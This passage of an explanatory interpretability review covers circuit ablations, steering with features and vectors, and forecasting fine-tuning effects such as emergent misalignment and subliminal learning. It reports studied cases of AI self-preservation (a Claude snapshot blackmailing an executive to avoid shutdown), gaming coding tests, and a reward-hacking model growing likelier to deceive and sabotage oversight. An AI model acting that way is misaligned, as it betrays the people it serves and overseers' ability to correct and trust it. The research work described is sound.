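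The evidence is weaker for the indirect-object task in that model. The circuits there had between 3 and 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Such poor circuits can be expected to vary, and their variation is little evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, so it may miss a stable core. Méloux and colleagues did not test circuits that researchers had built by hand, such as the one Wang and colleagues built.

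### What a circuit must include to forecast an ablation

The indirect-object circuit did allow one successful prediction about the intact model. The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit.

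They also devised a direct test of whether a circuit forecasts ablations, which they call completeness. Let $F$ be the average lead, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. The error is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

With nothing else removed, the 26-head circuit's lead differed from the full model's by 0.46 logits. The lead of a smaller circuit, without the backups or the negative name-movers, differed by only 0.1. When Wang and colleagues ablated a whole class of heads, however, the smaller circuit was much worse at matching the full model, because it lacked the model's backups. The 26-head circuit passed this test and also did well on random sets of heads. But a deliberate search found sets for which it was wrong by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the original lead.

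To forecast the effect of an ablation, a circuit would therefore have to include how heads behave both before and after it. This means removing the main heads, then measuring which backup heads gain influence and which opposing heads lose it. The forecast would have to specify the replacement value and account for how normalisation will change in the edited model. It would also need a range as well as an average, because the amount by which the model compensates for losing a single head varies so much between tokens. Finally, it would need some evidence that resampling the data or making reasonable changes to the method yields much the same circuit.

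After the top eight heads from Gong and colleagues' ranking were added to a circuit built around the name-movers, the error in the circuit's response to removing the name-movers fell from 0.47 to 0.24 logits. The remaining error is still large compared with the 0.28 logits by which zeroing the name-movers lowered the full model's lead, although the two figures come from different ablation methods. When Gong and colleagues ablated the same eight heads along with the name-movers, the resulting lead differed by 0.99 logits from the lead they got by ablating the documented backups. For eight random heads, the difference was 1.24 logits.

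Scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 runs of the model over the test prompts, while measuring the effect of ablating the name-movers takes one, so the method uses more compute than trying that ablation directly. It is more useful to someone who wants to remove the behaviour completely and needs to know what else to ablate. In GPT-2 small, removing the name-movers and the documented backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

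## Steering with features and directions

Ablating a head removes its output, whereas steering adds a direction to the model's activations, which researchers must first choose. They usually pick one that seems to represent a concept, because it is active on texts about the concept or separates those texts from others. They then expect that strengthening this direction will make the model express the concept.

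### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large sample of activations from one layer. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \ge \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each $a_i$ is the activation of one feature, and $v_i$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets $b$, the thresholds $\theta_i$ and the directions to minimise $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_0$. The first term is the squared error in reconstructing $h$, and the second adds $\lambda$ for each active feature. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, has 16,384 or more features for a single layer.

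People or language models label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-scale commercial model from Anthropic. Increasing the activation of one feature steered the model's answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

One way to steer is to clamp a feature, which means fixing $a_i$ at a chosen value $\alpha$ and decoding again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this and then add back the error $h - \hat{h}$. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the whole procedure reduces to

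$$\tilde{h} = h + (\alpha - a_i)\,v_i$$

So clamping amounts to adding the feature's direction, with a larger dose on tokens where the feature is quiet. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a different formula, where $a_{\max}$ is the largest feature activation on the prompt and $s$ sets the strength:

$$\tilde{h} = \hat{h} + s\,a_{\max}\,v_i$$

They don't add the reconstruction error back, so the model receives the autoencoder's imperfect copy $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$ even at $s = 0$. Some of the side effects may therefore come from this error rather than the feature.

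### Vectors from contrasting examples

A researcher can also get a direction without training an autoencoder. In Activation Addition, she runs one pair of contrasting prompts through the model, subtracts the activations at one layer, and adds the difference at one token position while the model writes. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h(x_n^{+}) - h(x_n^{-})\big)$$

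where $x_n^{+}$ shows the concept and $x_n^{-}$ does not. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises these recipes and adopts the average as simple and well supported. It notes that steering with autoencoder features is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

Different methods can produce unrelated vectors for the same purpose. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared manually constructed vectors for an author's style with vectors from a trained predictor. Their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05, about what two random vectors with that many dimensions would have. Both kinds were between 18 and 36 per cent as long as the activations they were added to. If both can impart the style, success with one is weak evidence that it is the variable the model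 itself uses to represent style.

### Input scores and output scores

In 2024, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tried to raise and lower social and political biases by steering with features. Arad and colleagues cite that study to caution that a feature's effect on the output is not fully clear from the texts that activate it. They measured what activates a feature and how it affects the output separately, for 100 random features from every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

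Both of their measures start from the logit lens, which converts a feature's direction straight into logits, as if no later layers existed. Let $L$ be the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. For the input score, Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and pick out the most activating token in each. With $T$ for these tokens,

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

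For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up with $s = 10$. They then find the token $t^*$ in $L$ that the model ranks highest, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(t^*)}{|V|}\right)p(t^*), \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For any highly ranked token the bracket is close to one, so the score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the feature's favourite word.

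One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" rather than "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affects the output by passing later layers information about the word just read. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a suitable strength, it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

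Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often produced a word that goes with the concept, such as "lenses" for a feature whose top word was "contact".

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts steering by counting how many tokens from $L$ appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no difference. Part of the gain comes from avoiding early layers, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 before filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, because the 20 tokens in $L$ define both the score and the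 measure of success.

### AxBench and the results that revised it

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text contains a named concept. The judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/i}$$

where $c$, $f$ and $i$ are the three ratings. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept often. These are the averages for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with the autoencoder features taken from two different layers:

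| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small adapter) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's figures | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
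| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Simple vectors such as the difference of means were among the best at this, which makes them another case of directions that detect a concept well but steer poorly.

Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score improves steering two- to threefold. This figure compares their filtered features with AxBench's original results. Against their own unfiltered rerun, the gain is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Filtering also drops every concept whose feature scores badly, while the other methods' averages cover the full set. The output score is still a useful screen because it needs only one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept, but it doesn't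 help an engineer who wants one of the dropped concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and treated each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on enough of the post's tokens. They then steered with the features from the 50 best matches between features and tags. On several forums, these features scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

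Leaving the output score out of this procedure made little difference. This is the best evidence for the original prediction, because activations alone were enough to find features that could make the model write about the concept. The result seems to conflict with what Arad and colleagues found, but the input score depends on exactly where a feature is active. A feature that promotes "hair" is probably most active just before the word, so it gets an input score of zero even if it is active only in texts about hair. Matching features to whole posts ignores position, so it would count such a feature as a success.

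The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature and kept only common topics with a close match. They took the LoRA score from AxBench's original concepts instead of rerunning LoRA on the new topics. LoRA might have scored higher on the new topics, as prompting did when they reran it, perhaps because the labels were simpler.

Researchers have not settled how to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features with the highest activation statistics was consistently not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe steered about equally well, so the paper proposes adding them to the selection.

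### How large a dose

Predictions are most reliable about which way the main effect will go. When subtracting the minus vector changed a determinant's sign, for example, it turned minus into plus as intended. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a similar result on an unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down in 22 per cent of cases in a test scenario. Turning up a "desperate" vector raised that rate, and turning up a "calm" vector lowered it.

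The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because the useful range of doses can be narrow. At a low dose, the "hair" feature did nothing. At a high dose, the model wrote "hair" again and again. A toy calculation gives a sense of how quickly this can happen. Suppose the odds of writing "hair" at any position are $e^{-8}$ to 1, and each unit of dose $\alpha$ adds 1 to its logit and affects nothing else. The probability is then

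$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{8-\alpha}}$$

| Dose | Probability at each token | Expected uses in 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 11.9% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 88% | 17.6 |

Arad and colleagues treated about three uses of the word in 20 tokens as the limit for coherent text. In the toy model, the word appears between one and three times at doses from 5.1 to 6.3. Halving the dose leaves almost no effect, and doubling it makes the model produce little except that word.

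Normalisation is another reason for collapse. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation and $k$ times as long, RMSNorm multiplies the original activation's contribution to the next layer's input by $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. For the style vectors, with $k$ between 0.18 and 0.36, that is a loss of 2 to 6 per cent. At $k = 3$ the loss is 68 per cent. As $k$ grows further, the normalised activation at every position becomes more like the steering vector alone, leaving later layers with little information about the prompt.

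Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest dose of each feature that made the model refuse at least 10 percentage points more often. They selected features that were more active on risky requests than on neutral text and had already shown some effect on the output, and turned each one up at doses from 0.25 to 20. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, only 2 of 75 features failed to produce this increase at layer 20, but 46 of 100 failed at layer 36. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 12 of 100 failed at layer 20 and 27 of 100 at layer 22. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 300 features failed at either of two layers. The keyword test caught only 57.5 per cent of refusals, so the true doses are probably lower than the measured ones.

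The directions partly predicted which features would need large doses. If two features have a cosine similarity of $c$, pushing by $\alpha$ along one also pushes by about $\alpha c$ along the other. Features with many close neighbours tended to work at smaller doses. At layer 20, the rank correlation was −0.546 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, −0.288 in the smaller Gemma, and weaker still in Llama. This measure helps in choosing which features to try first, but regressions based on it explained almost none of the variation in dose. Khan and colleagues attribute the smaller doses to neighbours that share the target behaviour. Neighbours that don't share it would presumably move as well, so a feature that is easy to steer may also have more side effects. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for later work.

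Doses are easier to forecast at the very end of a network. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used autoencoder features to edit the last layer of image classifiers. To weaken a feature, he changed each weight $w_{ij}$ from activation $x_j$ to class $i$:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|), \qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the feature's direction, and $\alpha_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the dose at which the class logit, excluding its fixed offset, reaches zero. If the logit is 6 and the lower sum is 3, that dose is about 2. The forecast is a lower bound because weights stop at zero instead of changing sign. As Flovik raised the dose on the dominant "church" feature, accuracy on churches stayed level and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes mostly held steady. The method works because only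 one matrix multiplication separates the edit from the output.

### The same feature on other prompts

A feature can have the expected effect on one prompt and none on another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which presents its results as preliminary, describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and both promote green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing feature B changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing feature A had no effect. Feature A feeds into later features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

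They then tested whether a feature's connections to later features predict its effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when shown the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding the connections to later features improved it to 0.355. Activating texts should do better in an ordinary search, because the researchers chose these features for looking alike. Even with the connections, much of the effect remained unpredicted.

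Steering vectors can also fail when the inputs shift slightly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained one vector to make a language model reproduce the outputs of a small random network on lists of integers. The vector worked on new integers of the same kind but failed when the researchers added 0.5 to each one. A fine-tuned model kept part of its accuracy on the shifted inputs. Testing only on inputs from the same source as the training data would have missed this failure.

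The best layer to steer also depends on the behaviour. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained vectors to reproduce a model's gains from reinforcement learning. Vectors in early and middle layers recovered most of the gain, although the logit lens showed no clear set of words in them. Vectors near the output were easier to read as words but steered less well. Arad and colleagues had found the best features in late layers, but they were trying to make the model use particular words. Improving how a model works through a problem probably requires a change that later layers can still build on.

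### Single neurons as directions

An engineer may not need an autoencoder to steer a model. Each neuron in an MLP layer has an output vector, the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and raising the neuron's activation by $\alpha$ adds $\alpha$ times that column to the residual stream. This is the same operation as steering with a feature, except that the direction comes from the model's own training.

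Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post based on about 20 hours of work, steered neurons directly in the smaller Gemma 2 model and concluded that testing neurons' causal effects can partly replace a learned dictionary.

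Newer evidence also suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job. That would make it easier to choose a neuron to push, but knowing its main job would not be enough to predict the result, since the two "green" features also looked as if they had one job each.

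### Side effects

Steering with a direction can have the intended main effect and still change other behaviour. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, the best features expressed the concept almost as well as a prompt did but scored lower overall. The rest of the gap must come from less fluent text or replies that followed the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", useful for checking what a feature means but less suited to a product. Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24 per cent of the steered results at layer 20 because the text had broken down. An engineer who looked only at the refusal rate in the remaining results would not see that damage.

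A feature's label is little help in predicting which other behaviours will change. Flovik found a "tower" feature that was active on both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected accuracy on churches, probably because the classifier can also recognise a church by its windows or steeple. Suppression also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which have no obvious connection to towers. The activations correctly showed where the feature occurred, but not which classes depended on it.

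Pushing a single neuron can change something as general as who the model claims to be. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of one model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 4.0 per cent of replies were off-topic. Such changes therefore seem uncommon for any one neuron but easy to find across a whole model.

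Newer methods try to limit the damage by moving activations along a curve instead of a straight line, or by adapting the steering strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite that scores steering on several dimensions, catalogues both kinds. Keeping the activation's length fixed would avoid the shrinking that normalisation causes, but a large enough rotation still replaces the prompt's information with the steering direction.

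Stronger steering may also produce a different behaviour rather than more of the same. In the blackmail scenario that The Decoder describes, moderate steering with an "angry" vector made blackmail more common. At high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. A test that counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement. In the same research, strengthening the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to game coding tests that it could not pass honestly, and in some of those runs its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

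## Forecasting what fine-tuning will change

A researcher who fine-tunes a model, instead of steering it, usually chooses only the training examples and leaves the edit itself to an optimiser. At each step the optimiser measures the loss $L$ on a few examples and shifts every trainable matrix $W$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

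where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The finished edit is the sum of all these steps, often spread over every layer. The examples also leave a great deal open. Many different changes to the weights would fit the same few thousand examples about equally well, yet lead to very different answers on subjects that the examples never touch.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began giving toxic and harmful replies to general prompts. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad task to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed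 as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far this extends. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Another model then graded replies to 44 prompts, ranging from "hey I feel bored" to questions about ruling the world. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of good advice did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

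Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. During this training, the model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones.

The change to the weights can be small. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who tried models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and adapters as small as a rank-one change to a single matrix. In that work, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could reach 40 per cent misalignment while 99 per cent of their replies stayed coherent. A rank-one adapter replaces $W$ with $W + ba^{\top}$, the same form as ROME's update. For an input $u$ to that matrix, it adds

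$$ba^{\top}u = (a\cdot u)\,b$$

which is steering along $b$ with a dose that depends on the input. So the number of changed weights cannot be the whole difficulty. The optimiser picks $a$ and $b$ to fit the examples, and nothing in the training controls what $b$ does on other prompts.

### Features that rise with misalignment

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer and applied it before and after fine-tuning. For each feature $i$ they computed the average rise in activation,

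$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\big(a_i^{\text{after}}(x) - a_i^{\text{before}}(x)\big)$$

where $E$ is the set of 44 test prompts. Out of 2.1 million features they took the 1,000 that had risen most and steered the original model with each. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of replies incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, partly because the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned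 models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in four open-weight models and found a similar result, so the result is not specific to one company's model. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62 per cent of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment.

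These findings identify directions that control the behaviour rather than just correlate with it. But they don't forecast the change, because the comparison requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

Wang and colleagues come closer to a forecast in an experiment that varied the share of wrong examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. An internal variable can plausibly change before behaviour does, because the probability of an output often responds steeply to an internal change, as in the toy calculation for the word "hair".

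Here the feature predicted the behaviour of other models, trained on a larger share of bad data. In the model trained on 5 per cent bad data, the feature's rise could be a warning of rare misbehaviour that 44 prompts failed to elicit, or it could be a false alarm. An engineer who sets the threshold low enough to catch this model will reject a model that passed its behavioural test. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often harmless fine-tuning raises the feature by as much.

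### Why one bad habit might bring others

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers lowers the loss by strengthening the characters that would give such answers, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

A toy model shows what this would mean for forecasting. Suppose the original model's replies are a mixture of three characters: a competent assistant (98 per cent), a decent but careless coder (1.5 per cent) and a malicious character (0.5 per cent). The assistant writes insecure code with probability 0.05, and each of the others with probability 0.5. If training multiplies each character's share by the probability that it would have written the example, then after four insecure examples the shares are proportional to

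$$0.98\times 0.05^4, \qquad 0.015\times 0.5^4, \qquad 0.005\times 0.5^4$$

or about 0.5, 75 and 25 per cent. Further insecure examples would remove what is left of the assistant, but never change the 3 to 1 ratio between the careless coder and the malicious character. That ratio comes entirely from the original model. Real fine-tuning does not follow this rule, but in any account of this kind the breadth of the damage depends on what the model had learned beforehand as well as on the new data. Two models could read the same examples and end up with very different amounts of malice.

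Some evidence supports this account. Reinforcement learning gives the model only one number per reply, which seems too little information to teach it a new way of being malicious. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that training draws on something already in the model. The rewarded o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona" in some of its written reasoning. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that controlled misalignment, they retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

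*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then tests by intervention whether they can produce the misaligned behaviour, with random directions as a matched control. This is a better test of the cause than using directions found only in a misaligned model, which might be a by-product of the training. A researcher who had such a subspace would know in advance where to look for the change, but would still need the training data to forecast its size.

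Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) made a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training to lose, about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The simpler explanation, that fine-tuning removes safety training, therefore does not seem to account for the misalignment here. The helpful-only version had scored 7 per cent for misalignment before the fine-tuning, because of bad replies in a few narrow areas. In reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training seems to matter there.

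*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may instead damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. This would have a different side effect. A model that only gives harmful characters more weight should still be able to play a kind doctor when asked, while a model whose characters have collapsed into one another should do this badly. The paper proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to keep its original answers to questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still turned harmful, reweighting alone would be enough to cause the harm. The paper also proposes tracking internal measures throughout training and comparing them with runs on matched harmless data.

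### Persona vectors and the training data

If the relevant character is already in the original model, a forecast might not need a fine-tuned model. An engineer could find the direction for the character and check whether the training data would push the model along it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions, which they call persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts with only a description of a trait in ordinary words. An automatic procedure turns this description into contrasting examples, and the vector is again a difference of means.

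The textbook describes using the vectors to monitor a model, and to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by steering with a negative dose. Both uses deal with a change after it has happened. To get a forecast, an engineer can instead measure the training data in the original model. One natural score is

$$s(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat v\cdot\big(h(x_n,y_n) - h(x_n,\hat y_n)\big)$$

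where $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length one, $y_n$ the training reply to prompt $x_n$, and $\hat y_n$ the reply that the original model would have written. The activation $h$ is an average over the reply. If $s(D)$ is positive, the data show more of the trait than the model does by itself. Subtracting the model's own reply matters, because a set of questions about crime could otherwise score high on "evil" just for its subject.

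After training, a researcher can also compute how far the model has moved along the vector, $\hat v\cdot(h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$, and compare it with how much of the trait the model now shows. A high correlation would support the claim that the vector tracks the trait, but it would not help anyone decide whether to start the training run, because both measurements require the finished model.

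Even the score computed beforehand rests on an assumption, that a direction which reads a trait in the data is also one along which training will move the model. Suppose training could only add one constant vector $b$, initially zero, to the residual stream at some layer. After one step on the whole data set, the movement along the persona vector is

$$\hat v\cdot b = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat v\cdot g_n$$

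where $g_n$ is the slope of the loss on example $n$ with respect to $b$. The activations in $s(D)$ do not appear in it. The model moves along $\hat v$ if a push that way would make the training replies more likely, and this need not match how strongly the replies activate the vector. Once a reply has opened with an insult, for example, the rest of it may activate an "abusive" vector strongly, although the model already predicts those words well and would learn little from them.

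An engineer could compute these slopes directly with one forward and one backward pass per example, which takes about as much compute as training on the same examples once. The slopes give only a first-order estimate, which would become less accurate as the weights moved.

### Reading the data and running a trial

A forecast based on a model's internals is useful only if it improves on forecasts that take less work. The most obvious alternative is to have a person or a language model read the training data. Any reader would have objected to some of the bad advice that Wang and colleagues used, such as never seeing a doctor. But the subtly wrong advice, which contained more technical detail, led to slightly more misalignment on average, so a reader who ranked the data sets by how bad they looked would probably have got the order wrong. Even an expert who found every security hole in the code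 would have had to guess that the educational framing made the difference.

Some data sets can also change a model's behavior without containing anything a reader would notice. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* describes subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Researchers told a model to love owls and had it write random-looking numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became more likely to prefer owls. The effect generally required both models to have the same starting weights or closely matched base models. The same numbers can therefore change one model and not another, so a forecast based only on the text can't be right about both.

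The other simple method is a trial run: fine-tuning a copy on part of the data and testing it. A trial can reveal any effect of training, including subliminal ones, if the test detects it. It also takes little effort when the full run is as short as the ones in these experiments. A trial could miss behaviour that appears only with more data or later in training, and the mixed-data experiment suggests that a persona feature might help there. But the engineer has to read the feature in a trained copy, so she still needs the trial run.

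The misalignment test in that experiment was also rather coarse, because it counted only replies that passed a threshold. A finer behavioural measure, such as the probability the model assigns to a fixed malicious reply, might also have risen at 5 per cent bad data. Before crediting the internal measurement with the earlier warning, one would want to see it outperform such a measure with the same number of model runs.

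Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, compared prediction with direct trials on equal budgets, though in small networks and with repairs instead of fine-tuning. He damaged parts of a network, recorded the consequences and trained a predictor to choose which parts to protect or repair. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the predictor did better than spending the same budget on trying repairs directly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, its advantage was about zero even though its predictions still carried over to new cases, so an accurate predictor may not be worth using in place of a direct trial.

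If a forecast misses misalignment, a little more training may correct it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent. They caution that this holds for the type of misalignment they studied. Developers would also need a test or a reading of the model's internals to reveal the problem before they knew to correct it.

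### Behaviour that nobody thought to measure

Researchers build a persona vector from a description of a trait, and they began the search for persona features with a test for malicious replies. Both methods start from a known trait, so they can at best forecast how much of it a model will show. They are worse at forecasting what form the trait will take. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong. No single feature matched the pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

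Groups of features predicted behaviour somewhat better. Models trained on obviously bad advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly bad advice, and they also gave more satirical or absurd answers. Wang and colleagues still say they have a limited understanding of how features relate to behaviour.

They also tried to find the features without the test prompts, by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the 100 whose activations rose most. An auditor could read through 100 features and might well notice the toxic persona. But to confirm that a feature causes harm, she has to steer the model with it and score the replies, so she needs some idea of which harm to look for.

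In one case, a feature did signal misbehaviour beyond the kind used to find it. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored zero on their misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity could have prompted someone to investigate, but it would not have let them predict these specific behaviours.

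Other methods compare the two models without starting from a particular trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. This would help an outside auditor, but the engineer who chose the data already knows the subject and needs to know what else has changed.

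Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compare single MLP neurons in a fine-tuned model with the same neurons in its base version. They do this for models with three kinds of planted behaviour: emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pre-training. To see what reuse means, let a neuron have activation $a$ and output vector $w$ before training, and $a'$ and $w'$ afterwards. The change in what it adds to the residual stream is exactly

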